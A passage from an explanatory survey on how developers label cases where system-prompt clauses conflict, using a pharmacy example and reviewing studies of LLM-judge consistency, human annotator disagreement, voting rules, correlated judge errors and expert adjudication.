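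Ranking the rules also had mixed results. When Liao and colleagues added the Model Spec's five levels of authority to the prompt, inconsistency fell for Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, rose for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku, and stayed about the same for Olmo. Even under a more lenient measure, which let a judge overlook violations of rules below root level, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of the exchanges.

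Training the judge worked better. Liao and colleagues had the original Gemma-4-31B judge each rule separately, then trained the model by rewarding it when its verdict on the whole list matched the strictest of those verdicts. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the model's verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of those on single rules, and the model reasoned for longer. The smaller Qwen3-8B also became much more consistent, but largely because it almost always answered that the list had been violated.

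This training treats the verdicts on single rules as correct. Liao and colleagues say it would be equally valid to train single-rule verdicts to match the verdict on the whole list, and that developers should choose openly between the two. The choice matters when clauses conflict. On the pharmacy's three clauses, this training would reward a judge for rejecting both the 70-word answer and the 45-word one, since each breaks a clause when the clauses are judged separately. That judge would be perfectly consistent but couldn't produce a preference pair.

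Liao and colleagues' last method, RuleForge, changes the rules instead of the judge. It extends the rewriting method from *Statutory Construction* to a whole list of rules. One model rewrites the rules while another searches for exchanges on which a panel of judges still disagrees, and a penalty discourages changes to the rules' original meaning. The panel is again one model, here Gemma-4-31B, with twelve interpretive instructions. Liao and colleagues ran the method ten times and kept the two highest-scoring lists. On 500 new exchanges, these lists changed 17.8% and 21.4% from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% from consistent to inconsistent.

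Both lists contain new rules that rank the others, which Liao and colleagues think may explain the improvement. But the rankings differ:

- The first list puts the user's explicit instructions above the safety and legal rules.
- The second puts the safety and legal rules above everything else.

If a user explicitly asks for dangerous information, the first list gives priority to the user's request, and the second gives priority to the rule against information hazards. Both lists received the best possible score for preserving the original meaning. Liao and colleagues also consider both valid interpretations, which is fair, since the original list had no ranking to preserve. They stress that the people who design the rules should choose the ranking and check RuleForge's output.

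This may be the paper's most useful result for a labeller. An explicit priority makes verdicts more consistent, and a model can supply one, but it may supply either of two opposite priorities. If the pharmacy's developer ran a similar search, the search might add "disclosure comes before brevity" or the reverse, and the judge's verdicts would probably become more consistent either way. Liao and colleagues haven't tested whether a more consistent judge leads to a better-trained model.

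### When judges agree on one of two readings

Even if a developer shows clause C to many judges and nearly all of them agree that the assistant should be formal with the pharmacist, it can be a mistake to treat the question as settled, as a study of the Thai bar examination shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave the same 15 essay answers to three qualified examiners and 26 judge models. Every rater also received the question, the official grading regulation and the model answer.

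They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but also works with numerical scores. The three examiners reached only 0.36, while a panel of three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) reached 0.77. These two numbers alone don't show that the models grade more reliably than the examiners.

The whole difference came from one of the three questions, which concerned company directors and people who deal with them in good faith. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the matter, and the regulation doesn't specify how to grade such an answer. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. On the five answers to this question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34, which is worse than chance. On the ten answers to the other two questions,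 the examiners and the models had the same alpha, 0.75.

Both readings are defensible, since a grader can reward the correct conclusion or can hold that a legal argument without its decisive section is hardly an argument. Yet 22 of the 26 models scored these answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, averaging 2.33, and even its scores weren't consistently in the strict range. The pattern held across model sizes, companies and prices, so a developer wouldn't have found the strict reading by adding more models to the panel.

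A majority vote of the 26 models would therefore have given a confident label with no sign of a dispute. Choosing the judge that agrees best with human graders doesn't solve this either, because a judge that shares the minority's reading will agree less with their average and won't be chosen. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of selecting judges has this bias.

The evidence is narrow because it rests on a handful of answers to a single question, and the minority is one person. With thirty examiners, the strict reading might be common or very rare. But the study does separate agreement where the regulation was clear from agreement where it was silent, which a single figure would combine. People and models agreed about equally well on the clear parts. On the silent parts, the models' agreement showed only that they fill the gap in the same way. Judges that agreed on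 clause C might likewise share a habit of reading "patients" loosely, which the developer who wrote the clause might not share.

### When agreement comes from saying "safe" every time

High agreement can also mean that a judge hardly distinguishes between cases. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to assess GPT-4o mini's answers to 356 English questions. Of these questions, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned overt harms such as violence. The judges gave each answer a yes or no on six criteria: whether it was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and whether it refused, gave warnings and explained itself. Vishnubhotla and colleagues then translated the exchanges into five other languages to see whether each judge would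 give the same verdicts.

On regulated advice, Command A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.09. This is the kappa paradox again, because the judge called almost everything safe and rarely repeated its few flags in another language. GPT-4o mini, judging its own answers, gave all of them the same safety verdict in all six languages. Agreement was therefore 100%, but alpha can't be computed when verdicts never vary. On overt harms, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts matched slightly less often than Command A's, at 97.39%, but had an alpha of 0.79 because they varied with the content. Some of the disagreement may come from the translations, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues produced with Google Translate.

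These figures compare each judge with itself. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report high disagreement between judges, across topics, criteria and languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers on regulated advice unsafe, reasoning that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted them. The evaluators in the stress test of the Model Spec also disagreed about how to read the same document, with a kappa of 0.42.

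Advice about medicines would probably fall into the category that divided the judges. If the pharmacy's developer asks only whether a 45-word answer listing nine of fourteen side effects is safe, the label may depend on which judge they use. The judges were more consistent on criteria that depend on visible features of the text. For regulated advice, four of the six had an alpha of at least 0.7 on whether a response contained warnings, and only Command A fell below 0.6. A developer will therefore get more dependable verdicts by asking whether the answer names all fourteen effects, or whether it says the leaflet lists more. Somebody else still has to decide whether A or B takes priority.

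## Using human annotators to decide

A developer can ask people instead of a judge model to choose between A (under 50 words) and B (every side effect), and use their verdicts as labels in the same way. The developer first has to decide who the annotators are, what they see, whether they rate one response or compare two, and how many label each case.

### Setting up the task

Researchers often recruit whoever is available. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 33 students from a graduate computer science course. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of whether models follow their developers' published rules, used three people hired through the recruitment platform Prolific for about $14 an hour. Companies can be more selective. OpenAI chose its labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers (Buyl,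 Khalaf and colleagues, 2025, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*). This makes labels more consistent, but it also excludes people with different views. Experts can still disagree, as the qualified Thai bar examiners did on points their regulation didn't cover.

When clauses conflict, what annotators see probably matters more than who they are. Ahmed and colleagues showed theirs one statement from OpenAI's Model Spec and asked only whether a response complied with it. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. Anthropic, in a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmless. None of these approaches would work for the pharmacy. Annotators who see only the patient's question and two answers don't know that the pharmacy wants short answers, so they judge by their own taste.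 Like judge models, annotators need to see the whole system message and any priorities the developer has already settled.

Many developers prefer comparisons because they expect people to find it easier to pick the better response than to give a score. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two possible responses. For each conversation, two students each scored both responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared them directly. Agreement was about the same in both formats. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons.

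Still, when Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into preferences, only 60% matched the same student's direct comparison. Scores have one clear advantage for the pharmacy, because two low scores show that both answers are unacceptable, whereas a comparison may still produce a winner.

With few annotators, a developer can easily miss a dispute. Suppose half of all pharmacists would choose the full list and half the short answer. Three pharmacists picked at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and the developer would then record a unanimous label for an evenly divided question. Ten pharmacists would all agree about once in 500 cases.

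### Working out which principle people favour

An annotator who prefers the complete 70-word answer to the incomplete 45-word one has put B above A, whether or not they thought about it. Buyl and colleagues call annotators' freedom to set such priorities discretion, and compare it to a court's freedom to weigh legal principles against each other. But courts have to give reasons and are subject to review, while annotators only pick a response. Buyl and colleagues therefore developed a way to infer annotators' priorities from their choices.

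They took 21 principles from a project that gathered public input on how a model should behave. Examples are "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each pair of responses, they asked GPT-4o which one adhered better to each principle, or whether neither did. There are three possible results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
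- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

Principles A and B conflict when the full list is compared with the short answer, because each favours a different one. If a 45-word answer and a 60-word answer name the same nine side effects, there is a consensus for the shorter one. If two 45-word answers name the same nine side effects in a different order, the principles are indifferent between them.

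These categories describe pairs of responses, but a genuine conflict is defined over all possible responses. For the medicine with three side effects, a 60-word answer naming all three and a 20-word answer naming two would count as a conflict, even though a 20-word answer could name all three. A developer therefore can't use the share of pairs in conflict to measure how often the clauses genuinely conflict.

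Buyl and colleagues then calculate three measures. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which an annotator picks the response that the consensus rejects. Priority is a weight $w_c$ for each principle $c$, which they fit in the same way as chess ratings:

$$\Pr(\text{annotator sides with } c \text{ over } c')\approx\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If pharmacists chose the full list in 80% of the pairs on which A and B disagree, B's weight would be about 1.4 higher than A's. Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

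Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets of human preferences, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs and agreed or were all indifferent in the rest. In the Anthropic data, annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least weight to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, though no principle prevailed in every conflict.

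The table compares people with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, and with language models before and after training on those reward models' scores. It measures discrepancy against people's overall preferences.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness: HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness: PKU | Discrepancy: HH-RLHF | Discrepancy: PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
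| Reward model (Mistral-7B) | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before training | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before training | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after training | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
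| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models follow people's priorities fairly closely, but the language models trained with them don't. In all four comparisons, the discrepancy was slightly higher after training, but the increase was within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to pass on people's priorities.

That conclusion depends on how they measured the models' priorities. They showed each model two responses and asked which was better, but training had changed how the model writes its own responses. A model could learn to write answers that people like without getting better at judging other answers. Both models are also small and old. The result is a good reason to test a trained model's priorities directly, but it doesn't show that human labels have no effect on what models write.

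"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for the 28.9%. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o decided what each principle favours, so some of the disagreement may come from its mistakes. Its near-perfect scores mean only that it agrees with itself. Some of the 28.9% is probably random error, because the reward models trained on the same labels went against the consensus less often.

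The wording of the question also affected the priorities. The PKU data includes separate labels for which response was more helpful and which was safer. The helpfulness labels had a discrepancy of 25.6% from the overall preference labels, and the safety labels had one of 32.1%. Both are larger than the discrepancies of the two reward models in the table. B will probably do better if the pharmacy's developer asks people which answer is safer than if the developer asks which is more helpful.

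### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree. They are a different team from the one that stress-tested the Model Spec. They used two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each response. After excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found that people disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

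Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Four concern refusals, including whether a model should have refused and how politely it did so. The table lists the other six. A disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
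| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, people disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. The pharmacy's conflict also involves length, but the longer answer contains information that could matter to the patient's health. Annotators who don't know why the pharmacy wants short answers or complete lists may treat the choice as a matter of taste.

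Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the responses, so the reasons they identified may not be the actual ones. When three of them sorted the same pairs, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.59.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest that disagreement between annotators depends only partly on the pair of responses they are judging. The most disputed pairs when people scored responses had an overlap of only 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most disputed pairs when people compared them. If the pair alone caused disagreement, the same pairs should be disputed in both formats. The low overlap probably understates how much the pair matters, because only two students labelled each one. Two people will agree half the time on a question that divides everybody evenly, so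 a pair can look settled in one format and disputed in the other by chance.

Standard training methods tend to hide disagreement between annotators, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 using the annotators' combined labels. One such model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was still 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences, but only 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. Similarly, a judge model tested on MultiPref picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 76% of those on which they were most divided. If the pharmacists split evenly over A and B, a model trained this way might learn a strong preference for one of them.

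Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, with a wider range when people are likely to disagree. On MultiPref, this model predicted which response people preferred as well as a standard model did, and it was better at finding disputed pairs. Given a random disputed pair and a random undisputed pair, it ranks the disputed one as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. This is too weak to identify disputed cases reliably, but it could help a developer choose which cases to send to more annotators. Later research, such as *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, has questioned the idea of a single correct label.

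### Checking responses against a written rule

People might agree more if they only had to apply a rule. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 60 responses from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three Prolific annotators and the same three models each judged whether every response complied with one statement from the Model Spec. The table gives the kappa between each annotator and every other rater.

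| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | – | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.23 | – | 0.01 |
| Annotator 3 | −0.02 | 0.01 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | −0.09 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people agreed with the judge models at least as much as with each other. They attribute the low kappa values to the kappa paradox, since most responses complied. But the same skew makes their comparison unreliable. If each rater passed 90% of the 60 responses, a kappa of 0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.26, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Annotator 3 agreed with hardly anyone, which might mean carelessness or a different reading of the rules. Repeating a few questions could have helped show which it was.

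Differences in strictness also lower kappa. Suppose one rater flags 20 of 100 answers and another flags only the five worst of those 20. They agree completely on which answers are worse, but their kappa is 0.35. Judge models also differ in strictness: across Ahmed and colleagues' main audit, GPT-4.1 was the strictest and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient. Two judges' scores for the same model on the same specification could differ by more than nine percentage points.

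One of the audit's examples also contains a conflict. A user's friend is unconscious beside a pool, and the user asks for CPR instructions while waiting for the ambulance. All three judges marked detailed instructions as a violation of the statement on imminent harm, which asks the model to try to prevent harm but also to avoid advice that could injure somebody if it is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the wording and missed its purpose. They noticed the problem by reading the judges' explanations. A developer who looked only at whether the judges agreed would have missed it.

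### Telling mistakes from missing instructions and real differences

When annotators disagree, some of them may have made a mistake, the instructions may have left something out, or the annotators may want different things. A developer can tell these causes apart only by having each annotator label the same case more than once.

| Reason for the disagreement | How it appears in the data | What reduces it |
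|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | People contradict themselves on repeated cases or fail checks with known answers. Errors are scattered, or come mostly from a few people. | More care, or more labels per case |
| Missing instructions | People are consistent, but disagree on cases that raise the same unanswered question. | A sentence that answers the question |
| Real differences of view | People are consistent, and each favours the same side across many cases. | Nothing in the instructions, unless they dictate the answer |

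Showing annotators some cases twice gives a rough measure of how much disagreement mistakes can explain. If everybody shares the same view but gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, two people will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of yes-or-no questions, and one person will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions. If two people disagree much more often than one person contradicts themselves, mistakes cannot be the only cause.

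By this test, much of the disagreement among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students might come from individual students being inconsistent. Each student's preferences from scoring matched their preferences from comparing in 60% of cases, while two different students agreed in 54% of cases when scoring and 59% when comparing. The students never repeated a case in the same format, so the change of format may explain some of the mismatch. The result still casts some doubt on the claim that most disagreement reflects real preferences.

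The pharmacy's clauses could produce all three patterns. An annotator who thinks a list of thirteen effects is complete has miscounted. If annotators disagree about whether to be formal with a pharmacist, the instructions probably don't specify who counts as a patient. If one annotator always chooses the full list and another always chooses an answer patients are likely to finish reading, they have different priorities. Collecting more labels will give a more accurate estimate of that difference but won't remove it.

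Asking annotators for a reason makes the patterns easier to see. Buyl and colleagues recommend recording the rationale for discretionary decisions. On the pharmacy form, annotators could state which clause the better answer follows and whether anything in the system message gives that clause priority.

### Whether people should have the last word

The evidence only partly supports the common practice among developers of treating human verdicts as the standard for judging models. In the Buyl team's data, people went against a consensus of principles in 14% to 29% of cases. People's preferences also changed with the format of the task, and in Ahmed and colleagues' small study, people agreed with each other no better than with judge models.

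People provide information that models don't, so a developer who wants to know whether people disagree has to ask people. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived labels from the probabilities that eight small language models assigned to each response. The models agreed with each other more than people did, but the cases they disagreed on had almost no overlap with the cases people disagreed on (at most 0.07). In the Thai bar study, only a human examiner consistently applied the strict reading.

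None of these four studies asked people directly which of two clauses in one system message should win. Buyl and colleagues come closest, but they infer priorities from choices between responses, and their principles are much broader than a word limit. A direct test would show people the full system message and the patient's question, then ask what the assistant should do and why. It should also let them suggest something other than A or B.

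Who should decide also depends on the question. A program can settle questions of fact, such as whether an answer names all fourteen side effects. The meaning of "patients" in clause C depends mainly on what the pharmacy intended, so someone at the pharmacy should decide it. The pharmacy can also choose whether disclosure should outrank brevity, within the law and its duty to patients. Crowdworkers have no special authority over that choice, even if their answers are perfectly consistent. A panel of patients could provide useful evidence, though, about whether people read long lists.

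Synthetic system messages usually have no real business behind them. A model invented the business and its clauses, so there is no original intention for annotators to recover. The developer training the model then has to decide which clause takes priority, and annotators can advise on that decision or apply it. If the developer gives annotators the conflict without a rule, the annotators' preferences become the model's policy by default.

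## Settling cases on which the deciders disagree

Suppose three judge models have to resolve the pharmacy's conflict between A (under 50 words) and B (every side effect). Two choose the full list and one chooses the short answer. This is a contested case, meaning that the deciders resolve it differently. The developer can take the majority's answer, give some judges more weight, ask an expert, or drop the case. The developer can also record the split itself as the label, treat asking the user as the correct behaviour, or amend the rule and label the case again. The best choice depends mostly on why the judges disagree, since voting can correct scattered mistakes but can't establish what the pharmacy wants.

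### What a majority vote can correct

Voting works well if every case has a correct verdict and the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose three judges choose between two verdicts, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right in 51.2 out of 52 cases, or about 98.5%. Two are right and one is wrong in 38.4% of cases, and one is right and two are wrong in 9.6%. A 2–1 verdict is therefore right in 38.4 out of 48 cases, or 80%, the same as a single judge.

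This is because two opposite votes cancel out. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and the winning side leads by $m$ votes, the odds that it is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

If judges are independent and each is right with probability $p$ = 0.8, the odds that the majority is right are 64 to 1 for a 3–0 verdict and 4 to 1 for a 2–1 verdict. A 3–2 verdict from five such judges also has odds of 4 to 1. The majority of three judges is right in 89.6% of cases, but all the improvement over a single judge comes from the unanimous cases.

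These odds hold only if both verdicts are equally likely to be correct before the judges vote. If the judges are deciding whether two clauses conflict, and only one case in ten contains a conflict, a 2–1 verdict of "conflict" is right 31% of the time. Cases without a conflict are so much more common that they produce more false 2–1 verdicts of "conflict" than real conflicts produce correct ones.

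### When judges share a reading

Judges who read a clause the same way also make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges, each right 80% of the time, behave like copies of one judge on half of the cases and err independently on the other half. They agree on 76% of cases, but their unanimous verdicts are right only 86% of the time. They are unanimously wrong in 10.4% of all cases, compared with 0.8% if they erred independently on every case.

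In this example, the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5, which is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known correct choices. Each judge was right on 91–93% of pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, $\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

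$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For these three judges, the effective number is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding five small, weaker open models to six leading ones made the panel more independent, raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models.

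Kohli (2026) found the same problem with a larger panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

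All nine were wrong on 51 items. About half of the wrong verdicts on those items were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the 1,000 pairs were contradictory. A panel asked to find conflicting clauses might well report too many conflicts too. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible, though, because a sizeable minority of the 100 people could have agreed with them.

### Weighting judges by their accuracy

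If some judges are better than others, their votes can count for more. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The odds in favour of the first judge's verdict are 9 to 1. When the other two agree with each other, their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. If the first judge disagrees with them, the odds favour the first judge by 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so the developer should follow the first judge, who will be right 80% of the time.

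Usually nobody knows how accurate the judges are. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating this from the votes alone. It assumes that every case has a true verdict that nobody observes, and that each judge has a fixed tendency to give each verdict when a particular one is true. The method starts from a rough guess at the true verdicts, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate each judge's tendencies. From these it recalculates the probable verdicts, and it repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The probability that the true verdict $t$ is $k$ is

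$$P(t=k\mid v_1,\dots,v_J)\propto \pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta^{(j)}_{k,v_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the vote of judge $j$, $\pi_k$ is the share of cases whose true verdict is $k$, and $\theta^{(j)}_{k,v}$ is the probability that judge $j$ votes $v$ when the truth is $k$. This lets the method distinguish a judge who misses violations from one who raises false alarms. Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the judges err independently.

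Dawid and Skene's method works well when raters are independent. In simulations of such raters in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Real models are not independent. In Kohli's tests, this method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

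*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when kappa between models is below 0.4. This makes sense if the judges are making mistakes, but kappa can also be low because a clause has two defensible readings. The method would then tend to treat the more common reading as correct and the judges who chose the other as inaccurate, and would give those judges' votes less weight on other cases too. Among the Thai bar examiners and the 26 judge models, it would probably have given less weight to the strict examiner.

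Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing a voting rule by testing several on a small set of trusted labels. When they did this for eight datasets, they selected a plain majority every time. For the pharmacy, the trusted labels would have to come from the pharmacy or, if it is invented, from the developer.

### How the make-up of a panel sets the labels

Privacy policies are a real example of one author writing clauses that conflict. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for promises that another part of the same policy undermines. A company might say that it doesn't sell personal information and, several sections later, that it gives identifiers to advertising partners. Brackin extracted such pairs from the policies of 123 companies and gave 293 of them to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A pair counted as a contradiction if at least two of the three models classified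 it as one.

GPT-5 mini voted "contradiction" on 16.4% of the pairs, Claude Haiku on 13.0% and Gemini on only 6.5%. The panel confirmed 33 contradictions, 16 of them by 2–1 votes with Gemini voting against. Replacing one of the other two judges with one that voted "contradiction" as rarely as Gemini would probably have reversed many of these 16 labels.

The voting rule mattered just as much. After Brackin removed one pair because a statement in it wasn't a promise, 32 contradictions remained, affecting 15 companies. All three judges agreed on only 12 of these, affecting 8 companies. Requiring unanimity lets the most cautious judge block a finding that the other two could pass under a majority rule.

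Seven months later, Brackin repeated the study with DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 as judges. The share of companies with a contradiction hardly changed, at 13.0% compared with 12.2% in the first study. But of the 12 companies whose contradictions Brackin could reproduce from the first study's final data, only 8 were found to have contradictions again. Contradictions about sharing data with third parties fell from 56% of the total to 43%. These differences matter for training because a model learns from the individual labels, not their total. The new judges may not be the only cause, since Brackin also used different models to extract the statements and sent the judges more pairs. No privacy experts checked the verdicts, so it isn't known which panel was more accurate.

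### Pooling judges and agreeing with clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) includes expert labels. Four models answered medical questions with the second half of the user's last message missing. A good answer would point out that information was missing, or ask for it. The same four models then judged the answers, and two independent clinicians rated 50 of them without seeing the models' verdicts. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the answers and the more lenient one 70%, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84%.

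The table shows how well different ways of reaching a verdict agreed with each clinician.

| Verdict is "appropriate" if | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician | Approved answers that the stricter clinician rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 says so | 0.26 | 0.40 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 says so | 0.55 | 0.45 | 9 |
| At least two of four judges say so | 0.30 | 0.35 | 16 |
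| At least three of four say so | 0.39 | 0.33 | 12 |
| All four say so | 0.56 | 0.38 | 8 |

The pooled judges agreed with the clinicians no more than the best single judge did. Requiring more votes to approve an answer mainly made the panel stricter. This improved agreement with the stricter clinician, but the unanimous rule also rejected nine answers that the more lenient clinician had approved, compared with three when two votes were enough.

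The stricter clinician also rejected eight of the 31 answers that all four judges approved. These results are exploratory, because the sample is small and the margins of error overlap heavily. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47), so whether a result is "closer to clinicians" depends on which clinician the developer means.

### Asking an expert, and scoring "ambiguous"

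An expert can tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from two defensible readings, which a vote can't do. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) includes a useful procedure for this, applied to deciding whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. GPT-5 judged each case under five differently worded prompts, and the majority verdict became the label. A clinician then judged a sample of 32 cases, weighted towards difficult ones, without seeing the labels, and disagreed with 15 of the labels.

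For these 15 cases, the clinician saw the panel's verdict and reasoning, and could then change their own verdict, keep it, or mark the case as ambiguous if both readings were medically defensible. Each decision required a one-line written reason. The clinician changed four verdicts, kept one and marked ten cases as ambiguous. The panel and the clinician therefore agreed on 17 + 4 = 21 cases and disagreed on one. Their overall agreement depends on how one counts the other ten:

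| Treatment of the ten ambiguous cases | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count as agreement | 31 / 32 | 96.9% |
| Leave out | 21 / 22 | 95.5% |
| Count as half | 26 / 32 | 81.3% |
| Count as disagreement | 21 / 32 | 65.6% |

The study reports the 96.9% and 81.3% figures. It rejects counting the ten as disagreement because the clinician accepted the panel's reading as defensible in the written reasons. But the clinician didn't accept it as the only defensible reading, so half credit seems fairest. The clinician had also seen only the panel's reasoning, which may have made its reading more persuasive. A developer who copies this procedure should show the expert the best arguments for each verdict.

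The four percentages don't provide labels for the ten cases. The clinician's reasons are more helpful because they show a common cause. The patient's chart didn't mention something the trial required. On a literal reading, the patient was ineligible, but the panel treated the patient as eligible for now because staff could check the missing fact at a screening visit. One sentence about missing information would probably settle most of these cases.

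Experts are expensive, though, and a pharmacist could identify the serious side effects but not set the pharmacy's priorities.

### What dropping a contested case costs

The easiest way to handle a split vote is to delete the case. Developers often keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it, which removes some mistakes but also the conflicts that most need settling. If judges are unanimous on easy cases and split on cases like the pharmacy's, the training set will mostly teach the model what to do when clauses don't conflict. When users ask about medicines with fourteen side effects, the model will fall back on whatever priority between the clauses it learned in earlier training.

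The conflicts that remain will also be one-sided. Suppose three judges each choose the full list in 70% of conflicts like the pharmacy's, independently of each other. They will be unanimous for the full list in 34.3% of cases and for the short answer in 2.7%. If the developer drops the other 63%, the full list will be the chosen answer in 93% of the conflicts that are left. A majority vote on all the conflicts would have chosen it in 78%. Dropping contested cases therefore exaggerates the judges' preference even more than voting does.

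Dropping a case makes sense if the system message is so garbled that no real developer would write it. It is also easier to justify in a test set, where a good model can be marked wrong for not matching an arbitrary answer. Even then, the dataset's builders should report how many cases they dropped and why. The trial-matching study began with 590 cases and kept the 552 for which all five judges had returned a usable verdict.

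### Keeping the split as a graded label

A developer can keep the case and record the vote, for example as 0.67 for the full list. This distinguishes a close decision from a unanimous one and weakens the push towards either answer in training. But three votes are a crude measure. A panel of three will split 48% of the time on a question where 80% of all possible judges favour the full list, and 75% of the time on an evenly divided question, so a vote of 0.67 could come from either kind of question.

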